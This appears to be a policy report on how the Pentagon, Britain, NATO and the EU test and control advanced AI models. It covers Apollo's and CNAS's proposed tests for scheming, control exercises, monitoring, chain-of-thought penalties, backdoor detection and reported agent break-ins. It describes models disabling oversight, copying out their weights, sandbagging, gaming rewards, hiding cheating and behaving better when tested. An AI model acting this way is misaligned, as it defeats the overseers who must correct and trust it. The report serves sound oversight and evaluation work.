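NSPM-11 also gave agencies until 3 October to revise their buying rules so that they can quickly bring in advanced models from several vendors. A second supplier strengthens the Pentagon's position in negotiations, but it can serve as a fallback only if staff have already tested its model and connected it to their systems. Central Command had used Claude in the war with Iran, and the Pentagon's 180-day removal period suggests that it did not expect to replace the model immediately.

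Using several suppliers protects the Pentagon better against a company's refusal than against misalignment. The companies are unlikely to all withdraw their models at the same time, but models from different companies can share the same faults. The summer's break-ins involved models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all use broadly similar training methods.

Termination under section 3(b) can be for default or for convenience. In a termination for default, the government ends the contract because the supplier has failed to meet its obligations, and can usually claim the extra cost of a replacement. In a termination for convenience, the supplier need not be at fault, and the government pays for the work already done. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, observed that the Pentagon used a rare exclusion power against Anthropic instead of these ordinary methods.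 Amodei had offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. The Pentagon argued in court that ordinary methods would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor. NSPM-11 now directs agencies to also end contracts in which an offending company is a subcontractor.

Agency heads may allow exceptions for up to a year if a relationship is necessary for national security, for example to meet an urgent operational need or to test a model. They must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. Events in April 2026 illustrate the need for exceptions. Only weeks after the president's ban, the NSA was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos, and the White House was discussing further collaboration with the company.

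None of this would help the Army headquarters much. If the Pentagon ended the contract over the faulty sightings, it might lose the only organisation able to retrain the model.

### The October 2026 reporting bill

The headquarters would gain more if the developer had to report the fault, as a Senate bill would require. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. It would give the Pentagon 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent reports that the companies would have to disclose their security measures, who can access their models' weights, and any past evasion of safeguards or "unprompted autonomous actions" by their models. They would have to certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and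 complete.

Companies would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. They would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model after discovering that the problem is "material". In the example, the fault would cause up to 14 wrong locations during those seven days.

The bill's main weakness is when the seven days start. A company would have nothing to report if it had not yet found a problem or had misjudged it, as Anthropic at first did with its models' break-ins. The $100 million threshold could also exempt a small developer whose model does dangerous work.

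Still, the bill would require suppliers to tell the Pentagon when a model misbehaves, even if no outsider has attacked it. It would not require the Pentagon to warn the units using the model or to approve a repair by a set date. The bill was only a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October, and it would take effect only if Congress passed it, separately or as part of a larger defence bill.

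## Proposed tests for misaligned models, and the research behind them

A supplier can report a fault only after somebody has found it, and ordinary trials may miss faults in a model that behaves well whenever people are checking. Apollo Research proposed tests for this problem in guidelines published in October 2025, and CNAS did so in a broader set of recommendations in March 2026. People from each organisation commented on the other's paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. Apollo evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, which gives it relevant experience but also an interest in more testing.

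### Apollo's background check

Apollo accepts that no test can prove that a model is inclined to behave as intended, but some tests can show that it isn't. It compares its approach to a background check, in which investigators look for reasons to distrust a person. The main thing to look for is "scheming", in which a model pursues misaligned goals and hides its abilities or objectives. Apollo wants agencies to test for at least eight behaviours:

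| Behaviour | What the model attempts to do |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Disable the mechanism that monitors it |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy out what it believes are its own weights |
| Sandbagging | Perform worse than it can, on purpose |
| Sabotage | Undermine a task or system |
| Covert whistleblowing | Pass on information without telling the user |
| Reward hacking | Game the measure of its success |
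| Covert privilege escalation | Secretly get into a restricted tool |
| Intentional lying | Misrepresent facts, including its own actions |

The list turns the Pentagon's principle that AI should be "reliable" into things testers can count. Sandbagging also matters for the government's other tests, because a model that hid its hacking skill could score below the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model and miss the early review.

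Agencies would also have to decide whose intentions to use when judging whether a model is misaligned. Apollo points out that a model can follow its developer's published rules and still conflict with the agency using it, for example if the rules protect privacy and the agency gathers intelligence. A model that openly refuses a task may be no use for that job, but the user knows it refused. If it quietly does the task badly instead, the user gets poor work that looks finished. Testers should therefore record open refusals separately from covert failures.

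Apollo's other set of tests, called "control evaluations," concerns the Pentagon's "governable" principle. They examine the safeguards around a model, such as human approval for important actions, limits on what it can access, and a way to shut it down. Apollo likens them to a second parachute, in case the first set of tests misses a misaligned model. People act as such a model and try to cause harm despite the safeguards.

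A good result is meaningful only if the human testers imitating the model are at least as capable as it would be, and if the safeguards work as well in real use as in the exercise. The first condition is getting harder to meet. A small team of human testers could hardly imitate the 700 or so agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face in July.

Apollo would run both sets of tests first in the laboratory, where a misbehaving model can do little damage. Models that passed would move to realistic trials, starting with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as document automation. Testers would then gradually raise the stakes. According to Apollo's one-page version of the proposal, they would also use data close to what the model would handle once deployed.

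If a model did something suspicious in a trial, testers would rerun the situation thousands of times in the laboratory to see what it might have done next, which is impossible with a human suspect. Anthropic used a similar method to investigate Mythos 5 after the summer's incidents.

### A pass mark for a supply agent

Apollo's sample rule for setting acceptable failure rates before testing leaves the numbers blank, including the hours of human testing, the testers' experience and the number of failures allowed. Suppose the Army fills in the blanks for an AI agent that drafts supply plans and may later send orders to depots. The numbers here are only illustrative:

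| Stage | What happens | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, normal instructions | 4,700 independent tests on a simulated supply network | No more than one covert failure |
| Laboratory, under pressure | 500 tests that give the agent a harmful goal and urge it to pursue it | No more than 25 covert failures |
| Control exercise | Testers act as a misaligned agent 60 times | Staff and monitoring software stop every attempt |
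| Unclassified trial | The agent drafts 1,000 real plans but cannot send orders | Any covert failure sends it back to the laboratory |

The two laboratory rules differ because Apollo considers the circumstances as well as the failure rate. It might tolerate some failures when testers strongly push a model towards a bad goal, but none when the model develops such a goal by itself.

Either at most one failure in 4,700 tests or none in 3,000 would rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but the 3,000-test rule would reject more good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 attempts would pass the 3,000-test rule about 74 percent of the time and the 4,700-test rule about 92 percent of the time. The extra 1,700 tests should require few resources in a simulation.

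The rule also needs a limit on repeated attempts. Suppose the supplier submits a new version every month, each with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will pass within a year. The test plan could require more tests after each failure.

If the agent's errors are random, the Army can estimate how often one will get past the safeguards by multiplying the agent's failure rate by the rate at which the safeguards miss failures. But a scheming agent might act only when the safeguards are weakest, so the Army would need to know how they perform at their worst.

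Apollo concedes that the science of testing is "not yet close" to identifying a precise threshold for scheming. It would use failure rates mainly to reject models that clearly fall outside tolerable limits. An agent with 40 covert failures in 4,700 tests should obviously not pass, but the difference between one failure and two is mostly chance.

A contract still needs a clear threshold for passing. Apollo proposes setting it in "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of contract that the Pentagon used in 2025 to buy prototypes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The Pentagon can award a production contract after an official decides that the prototype has met its "success metrics". If passing the tests were one of these metrics, a supplier whose agent failed would not get the production contract.

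This gives the Pentagon leverage while the supplier still has something to gain, and officials could do it without waiting for new rules. It would be especially useful for custom military models, which outside researchers will probably never be able to examine. However, the official who applies the metrics may be keen to field the system, and the metrics can include subjective judgements. The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models would also leave little time for testing. The Army could run 4,700 simulated tests in that period, at about 157 a day, but it might not have 1,000 real supply plans to draft in the time left.

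### Exercises that assume the model is misaligned

CNAS also recommends control exercises, in which testers would have the powers a misaligned model might have, such as reading and sending email or opening code repositories, and would look for ways to cause harm undetected. This is probably the most practical proposal, because the Army would learn something useful about its safeguards even if nobody could tell whether the agent was misaligned.

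*Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, a May 2026 America First Policy Institute paper by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, warns that requiring people to approve an agent's actions is slow and expensive, and can lead tired reviewers to approve everything. The paper favours using small, trusted models to monitor larger agents and refer suspicious actions to people. If an agent took 10,000 actions a day and the monitor referred 1 percent, staff would have 100 to review.

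The monitor could come from another company. CNAS advises agencies that use AI for sensitive work to buy from at least two independent developers, partly so that one developer's model can check the other's. The labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues supports this, because models from other developers misjudged Claude's refusals far less often than Claude Mythos Preview did.

A second monitor helps more when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose two monitors each miss one bad action in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one in 100. If the second misses half of the actions that got past the first, both will miss one in 20. The leading developers use similar training methods, so their models probably miss some of the same actions.

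CNAS also wants outside evaluators, because developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models and different evaluators may find different faults in the same model. Anthropic's pre-release audits of Mythos 5 missed the severity of its misalignment, which suggests that even a developer willing to disclose problems can miss them. Outside evaluators would need security clearances and close access to the model, which could take months to arrange. CNAS therefore proposes clearing technical experts in advance so that the government can call on them in a crisis. It also wants CAISI to add alignment to its priorities, including whether models can deceive strategically or communicate covertly.

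### Models that recognise a test

All these tests are less informative if the model knows it is being tested. In some of Anthropic's 2025 misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. CNAS suggests that the growth of reinforcement learning may be making models much more aware of tests.

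A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently. But when Anthropic inhibited the parts of Sonnet 4.5 associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more, so the suspicion had probably been making its test results look better.

Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 1 percent of the others. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1 in 500. If the model never suspects a test in service, its failure rate there will be 1 in 100, five times the measured rate. Testers could correct for this if they knew how often the model recognised tests, but a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

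Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, and the incidents of summer 2026 show that recognising a test does not always make a model behave well. OpenAI's agents knew they were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models apparently believed they were in a simulation while they attacked real organisations.

Mistaking a real situation for a test could be especially dangerous in the armed forces, which make exercises resemble war. An AI agent that believed a real operation was an exercise might ignore the possibility of real casualties. Testers therefore need to check how an agent behaves when it is wrong about its situation, as well as how often it recognises a test.

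In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators need deeper "white-box" access, which generally means examining a model's internal workings as well as its answers. Anthropic needed such access for its Sonnet 4.5 experiment. A government tester who can reach a model only through a cloud service, as CAISI did with American models in its GLM-5.2 assessment, could not repeat that experiment. An agency could ask for white-box access in its contract, perhaps at the developer's own site if the developer would not hand over the weights.

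CNAS mainly recommends making the tests more realistic by running them in simulated environments that closely copy national security systems, similar to the cyber ranges where people practise attacking and defending networks. These environments could also help show whether a military setting itself makes misalignment more likely, which researchers have barely studied. CNAS thinks it might, because models learn from a great deal of fiction in which military AI turns on its operators.

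Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same supply task for a hospital and for an army. If the agent misbehaved in 2 percent of the hospital runs and 4 percent of the army runs, about 1,000 runs of each would probably be enough to detect the difference.

But realism can make a test more dangerous, because a convincing test may need real data, working tools and connections to other systems, which a misaligned agent could use to do damage. Apollo's sequence starts with the safest settings, which are probably also the easiest for a model to recognise as tests. The most informative results might therefore come only after the agent has gained access to sensitive systems. A detailed but isolated copy of a military network would reduce this problem, though it would be expensive to build and keep up to date.

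### Why punishing visible reasoning can backfire

Many models write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer. This "chain of thought" can help testers because models sometimes state in it that they intend to deceive someone or get around an instruction. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025 on conversations representative of real use, the model sometimes made up facts and citations or claimed to have done things it had not, and its chain of thought contradicted what it told the user.

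An obvious response is to penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. CNAS warns that this may hide the problem instead of fixing it. Suppose a model earns one point for each task it appears to complete. Honest work succeeds 60 percent of the time and cheating always succeeds. The developer then deducts 0.8 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating:

| What the model does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward after the penalty |
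|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cheats and mentions it in its reasoning | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The penalty makes open cheating the worst option, but cheating without mentioning it still scores better than honest work. If the model happens to do this, training will strengthen the behaviour, even if the model did not intend to hide anything at first. Testers will then see fewer mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning and may conclude that it has improved.

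The result is not inevitable, since a model might learn to work honestly before it discovers silent cheating. CNAS considers the risk greater when training is more aggressive. The safest remedy would be to penalise the cheating itself, but a developer can do that only if it can detect the cheating some other way.

Government contracts could create the same incentive. If the Army rejected an agent because of a suspicious sentence in its reasoning, the supplier could train the next version not to write such sentences. Apollo's pass mark would be safer if it counted what the agent did or attempted, and testers used the reasoning to decide what to investigate. Crovitz and colleagues recommend keeping records of an agent's reasoning for investigators to study after an incident. This should be fairly safe as long as developers do not train on the results.

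Under this approach, a tester might read an agent's clear plan to deceive and still have to pass the agent because it never acted on the plan. Apollo's idea of sending suspicious cases back to the laboratory is a compromise that would let the tester delay approval without automatically failing the agent.

In another example from CNAS, an agency could do harm with a sensible-looking rule that banned suppliers from ever permitting cheating in training. The ban would rule out a method that appears to help. In one experiment, Anthropic told models during training that exploiting loopholes was acceptable, and their cheating did not then spread into wider misbehaviour. The models still cheated, but developers could deal with that separately through the instructions they give the models in use.

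### Records of how a model was trained

Since training can hide a fault, an agency may want to know how a developer produced a model as well as how it performs. Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to behave normally until they encountered a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and further safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. An agency with full access to the finished model could still have missed the problem.

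CNAS therefore recommends training records that outsiders can verify. One common tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. A developer could give the Army a hash of its training records after each stage. If a dispute arose later, an inspector could recalculate the hashes to check whether the developer had changed the records since then.

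A hash doesn't show that the original records were complete or that the training data were good. Inspectors would also need to check that the recorded training produced the model. According to CNAS, the harder problem is proving useful facts about the data and methods without revealing trade secrets. For example, the Army might want proof that a supplier had not penalised suspicious reasoning during training, while the supplier would want to keep the rest of its method private.

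### What the government has adopted

NSPM-11's standard test methods, due on 3 October 2026, could have brought some of these proposals into government practice. No public version seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can't tell whether they include acceptable failure rates or tests for scheming.

The nearest published document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026). "Super intelligence" (SI) is the government's new name for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts see the name as an aspiration, not an accurate description.

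The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The definition explicitly excludes actions caused by an attacker's hidden instructions or a planted backdoor. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information. The definition addresses a gap in NSPM-11 and NSPM-12, whose security provisions deal mainly with threats to information.

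The definition is still fairly narrow. A planning program that sent every convoy a tonne too little fuel might not qualify, because it would not have broken through any limit or escaped oversight. In its press release, the NSA (2026) describes control incidents more loosely as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent", and the convoy error would probably meet that description.

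Several of the practices resemble the proposals from Apollo and CNAS:

| Proposal | October guidance |
|---|---|
| Test the safeguards around a model | Yes, using both people and AI systems, before relying on the safeguards |
| Assume that the model may work against its operators | In part: expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses often |
| Use outside evaluators | Yes, work with independent auditors and evaluators |
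| Set an acceptable failure rate in advance | Not among the ten key practices, though organisations should score the severity of incidents |
| Buy from two independent developers | Not among the ten key practices |

Other practices seem to reflect the summer's incidents. Developers should restrict communication between agents, give them clear instructions about the limits of a task, and strengthen containment before restarting them after an incident. They should also run drills and notify the government.

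The guidance is mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to organisations that use them. The NSA calls it particularly important for people who protect national security systems. But it is voluntary and sets no standard that an agency must meet before using a model. That fits the administration's general approach. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on 29 September the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

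NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and elsewhere, prompted by the 2025 AI Action Plan. NIST intends to update its general guidelines for responding to computer incidents and clarify what developers, deployers and users should each do. For the Army's supply agent, the update could settle whether the supplier or the unit has to preserve the evidence after a failure.

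### Government research programmes

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, also called for research in three areas. Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model, control research develops ways to monitor and restrain a model that may be untrustworthy, and adversarial robustness research aims to make models harder to poison or hijack. The plan gave a leading role to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, working with CAISI.

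DARPA ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021. Its newer AI Quantified (AIQ) programme seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do. Unlike a record of successful trials, a guarantee could cover situations that nobody had tested. But proof that a model can perform a task would not show that it will, and a sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability.

Another DARPA programme, SABER, is building a team and tools to attack AI systems meant for the battlefield and find their weaknesses. This is close to the red-teaming that Apollo and CNAS want, but it simulates attacks by an enemy. The same team could probably learn to run control exercises, in which the threat comes from the model itself.

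The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, started its TrojAI programme in 2019 to detect backdoors in trained models. Researchers received collections of models, some with planted backdoors, and built software to identify the affected ones. Some methods look for unusual patterns in a model's weights, while others search for an input that triggers the hidden behaviour.

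Planted backdoors are useful for research because the organisers know which models are faulty and can score each detector. They don't know this about models that become misaligned in ordinary training. When faulty models are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly clean ones. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean models. If an agency checks 1,000 models and 10 have backdoors, the detector will flag 9 of those and 99 clean ones. Investigators would then have to work out which 9 of the 108 flagged models had backdoors.

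There is still no reliable method of detection. Crovitz and colleagues describe an October 2025 experiment in which researchers used only 250 malicious documents to implant backdoors in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The number of documents needed did not appear to grow with model size, so an attacker might need to tamper with only a tiny fraction of a much larger model's training data.

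In NSPM-11, the White House made research on the four required properties a priority but did not say how much to spend. Crovitz and colleagues propose about $50 million a year for DARPA and the National Science Foundation. That is more than three times CAISI's annual budget, but a sixth of what Hegseth expected to save each year by shrinking the operational test office.

Their support is notable because the America First Policy Institute backed the government against Anthropic in court and strongly favours rapid AI adoption. Like CNAS, they see unreliable behaviour as an obstacle to using AI agents. They argue that research on reliability benefits every developer and user, so each company has too little reason to pay for it.

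Companies have some reason to pay, since customers want agents that follow instructions. CNAS acknowledges this but thinks competition leads developers to neglect problems with a distant or uncertain payoff. The case for public money is strongest for work where companies have the least incentive or access, such as studying how models behave on classified networks or finding ways for outsiders to check a developer's claims.

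Crovitz and colleagues also suggest prizes, which would let the government pay only for successful work. A prize needs a result that judges can measure, so prizes would work better for finding planted backdoors, where the organisers know the answers, than for a general search for ways to understand a model. Researchers without other funding might also be unable to afford several years of work for a chance of winning.

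The planned AI test range could support several of these projects, including control exercises and comparisons of civilian and military tasks. Without a shared range, an Army unit wanting to test its supply agent realistically would have to build its own copy of the supply network or let an unproven agent use the real one. NSPM-11 made the range depend on available funding, and no public plan for it seems to have appeared. CNAS suggests that the new national security AI institutes provided for in the fiscal 2026 defence act could also contribute to realistic test environments.

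## How Britain, NATO and the European Union assure defence AI

Except for autonomous weapons, American agencies largely decide for themselves who approves an AI system and on what evidence. Britain's Ministry of Defence has rules on both points that cover nearly everything from targeting software to chatbots for personnel staff. NATO's members share a set of principles, but each applies them in its own way. The European Union has a binding AI law that excludes military systems, although it covers the large commercial models that suppliers use to build some of those systems.

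### Britain's approval process

The British rules are in the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. A system is "dependable" to the extent that a user can rely on it to work safely, securely and correctly in a given setting. JSP 936 is internal policy, not a statute, but ministry staff have to follow any instruction that uses the word "must". It explicitly covers large language models and reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's AI test manual leaves out. It exempts public search engines and low-risk uses of office software.

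Every major part of Britain's Ministry of Defence must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for the assurance of its AI projects. All of them had appointed one by the time of a 2025 progress report, according to UK Defence Journal. A team building an AI agent for the British Army that plans supply deliveries and sends orders to drivers, for example, would have to identify its officer and, if the project carried medium or high risk, tell that officer about it. The ministry also recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent check for large or ethically risky projects.

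The team then rates the project by the likelihood and impact of possible harm. The rating determines who has to approve it:

| Risk rating | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The part of the ministry running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |

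The weak point is that the team rates only the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 orders a week and 1 percent of them are wrong. If staff catch nine wrong orders in ten, one a week will reach a driver, but if they are tired and catch only half, five will. A team that assumed alert staff might rate the project as moderate and keep the decision inside the Army, where nobody from outside would question the assumption. Rating the risk as if there were no safeguards would avoid this, but would send many fairly harmless projects to the top of the ministry.

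Outsiders can't tell how strictly teams score their projects. The scoring toolkit is in a second part of JSP 936. *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military ethics tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory, lists that part as unavailable to the public.

### The evidence behind an approval

The team has to define the conditions the agent is designed for, such as road types, fleet size and communications quality. Testers must then show that it performs well across these conditions and behaves safely outside them. A separate verification team uses its own data, much as the Pentagon's manual requires. The confidence needed depends on the harm a failure could do, but JSP 936 sets no numerical threshold.

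The team must also analyse how it divides work between people and the agent, to ensure that people stay in control of the agent's effects. It must set out where people exercise that control and who is ultimately accountable in every situation where the Army plans to use the agent. This requirement is the closest thing in JSP 936 to a statement that a system is controllable.

If people currently do the job, the team can argue that the agent poses no more risk than those people do. This comparison is a fair test of average accuracy, but it could miss a misaligned agent, whose errors compound instead of cancelling out.

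Once the agent is approved, staff must monitor its performance and check that it is still working in the conditions the testers covered. After an update, testers must recheck the old behaviour as well as the new. If the agent starts to behave outside acceptable limits, the Army must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. NSPM-11, by contrast, does not specify what an agency should do with a failing system. Each part of the ministry must also send the second permanent secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence.

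### Commercial models under the British rules

JSP 936 requires the ministry to have as much confidence in a model it buys as in one it builds, but the rules are hardest to follow for bought models. For example, they require a record of where all the training and test data came from. Developers trained the leading language models on vast amounts of text from the web and do not publish complete records of it, so the Army could hardly comply if it built its supply agent on one of them.

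A clause on "tailoring" in JSP 936 lets a team depart from a requirement it cannot meet, as long as it assesses and manages the additional risk. But if the problems in assuring a system leave too much risk, the ministry must not adopt it. JSP 936 provides no measure for telling the two cases apart. The published part also has no specific test for a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is being evaluated.

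In a cover note, the ministry called the rules an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Its Defence AI Centre has since published a practitioner's handbook, which the law firm Burges Salmon considers an important guide to the evidence the ministry expects. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the requirements and the practical challenges that remain in applying them.

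Britain is also much more exposed than the United States to foreign export controls, because American companies make most of the leading closed models. The US government can cut off a British user even if the supplier is willing to help. JSP 936 advises teams to check whether such controls could stop the ministry from maintaining, changing or operating its AI. The American controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 show how quickly this could happen.

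### The AI Security Institute's access to models

Much of the British government's expertise on misaligned models is in the AI Security Institute (AISI), outside the Ministry of Defence. The institute, founded in 2023, studies what advanced models can do and tests ways of reducing the risks. JSP 936 gives AISI no part in approving military systems, and the institute has no power over developers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes a plan to develop good practice with companies, without trying to "mandate requirements".

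In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, moved AISI into an AI taskforce that answers to him, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the taskforce's remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth. The move brings the institute closer to the prime minister but puts the people who look for faults in AI inside a unit set up to promote it, a conflict similar to the one in the Pentagon's AI office.

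AISI usually tests leading models before release, but only because the developers agree to it. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Two weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until American officials had tested them. An American official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

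*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the White House dropped the request in October. Britain's AI minister said that the institute would keep its early access. But the episode showed that Britain could lose its best source of independent evidence about a model without having any say. A defence ministry that planned to rely on AISI's results would need other evidence ready.

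### What AISI has measured

AISI studies loss of control partly by testing the skills a model would need to escape its operators. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 reported that success rates on AISI's self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. These figures are a year old and measure whether models can copy themselves, not how often they would try. The unsanctioned actions that agents took in AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026 are better evidence of inclination, although the researchers had not designed the exercise to measure it.

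A more recent evaluation by the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own computers, neither a supplier nor a foreign government can switch it off. The gap roughly indicates how much cyber skill the ministry would give up for that independence. However, both models are Chinese, and British officials would worry about hidden faults in them.

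British security officials now treat loss of control over AI as a possible threat in itself. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax opened a House of Lords debate by quoting a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). On 29 November, AISI wrote to Burnham that it believed, though with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He read part of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day (transcribed in Byrne, 2026).

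The letter also said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). A Ministry of Defence team applying JSP 936 to an agent built on a leading model therefore cannot rule out misalignment. It can only show that the agent performed well in tests and that people could probably limit the damage if it went wrong.

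### The Cabinet committee and the call for a bill

On 30 November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes the committee's task as unlocking the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. Burnham also set out four principles for a proposed international agreement, the Manchester Compact. The first is that AI should do what people want, and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. This closely matches NSPM-11's definition of controllability, but the announcement added nothing to JSP 936 and gave the committee no role in approving military systems.

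Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham put international principles ahead of a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A bill could help the armed forces even if it exempted them. For example, if it gave AISI a legal right to examine any model sold in Britain, developers could no longer avoid examination, and the Ministry of Defence would have more evidence about what it was buying.

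### NATO's principles and its unfinished certificate

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021, including reliability and governability. The reliability principle calls for systems to be tested and assured for their intended uses throughout their life. NATO members agreed under the governability principle that people should be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to take steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system misbehaves. Because those two steps are only examples, the principle allows for other corrections and is closer to controllability than the Pentagon's version, which names only disengagement and deactivation.

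CADE's *NATO establishes review board to govern responsible use of AI* records that NATO defence ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022, with one nominee from each member state. Its main job was to turn the principles into a certification standard that companies and armed forces could use. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) gave the end of that year as the completion date. In November 2024, the British ministry described the standard as still in development, and no finished version seems to have become public since.

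NATO revised its AI strategy in July 2024, partly because of advances in generative AI. It kept the six principles and added the aim of an alliance-wide system for testing AI, drawing on test centres in member countries. By sharing results, members could rule out much lower failure rates than they could alone. If each of the 32 members ran 3,000 trials of the same model without a failure, each could rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Their pooled trials could rule out a rate of about 1 in 32,000. But this works only if members test the same version in similar conditions and are willing to share their failures.

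The principles are political commitments, and NATO has no inspectors to enforce them. Under the review board's rules, staff who run AI projects for NATO itself must periodically assess whether they are following the principles, and must comply with the certification standard once it exists, while member governments "may choose" to use the board's methods.

NATO's military command bought a version of the Maven targeting system in 2025, so the project's owners would have to complete a self-assessment. A British officer might still be unable to rely on that assessment, because JSP 936 requires the responsible senior officer to check that foreign AI meets British policy. The ministry also applies British rules to the AI it uses abroad. If other members have similar requirements, a multinational headquarters could need several approvals for one system. A shared certificate could reduce the duplication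 if national officials trusted it.

NATO members have some binding duties under other treaties. Most of them, including Britain and every EU member, have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a legal review of new weapons. The United States and Turkey have not. The review determines whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use, so it may cover a weapon that nobody can direct at a lawful target, but it would not usually cover an AI agent that manages supplies.

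### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight for many high-risk uses of AI. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armed forces or private contractors. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member state, so each government decides how to test a military system, who approves it and how much human control it needs.

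The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells the same surveillance software to an army and a police force, the police version must meet the Act's requirements. The army could benefit from the resulting tests, although they would show little about how the software performs when an enemy tries to deceive it.

The Act also places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. These are strictest for models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a language model is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token, or small piece of text, in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A network that only recognises vehicles would normally take far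 fewer operations to train.

Developers above the threshold must test their models, including by simulating attacks, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It lists loss of control as one of four risks they must always assess, and defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Meta declined to sign the code but must still meet the legal duties. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

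These duties reach military suppliers indirectly. If a French company builds a supply agent for the army on a commercial model that is also sold to businesses, the agent is outside the Act, but the model's developer must still have assessed whether people could lose control of the model. The army would then get a model that its developer had examined for misalignment, which JSP 936 does not explicitly guarantee.

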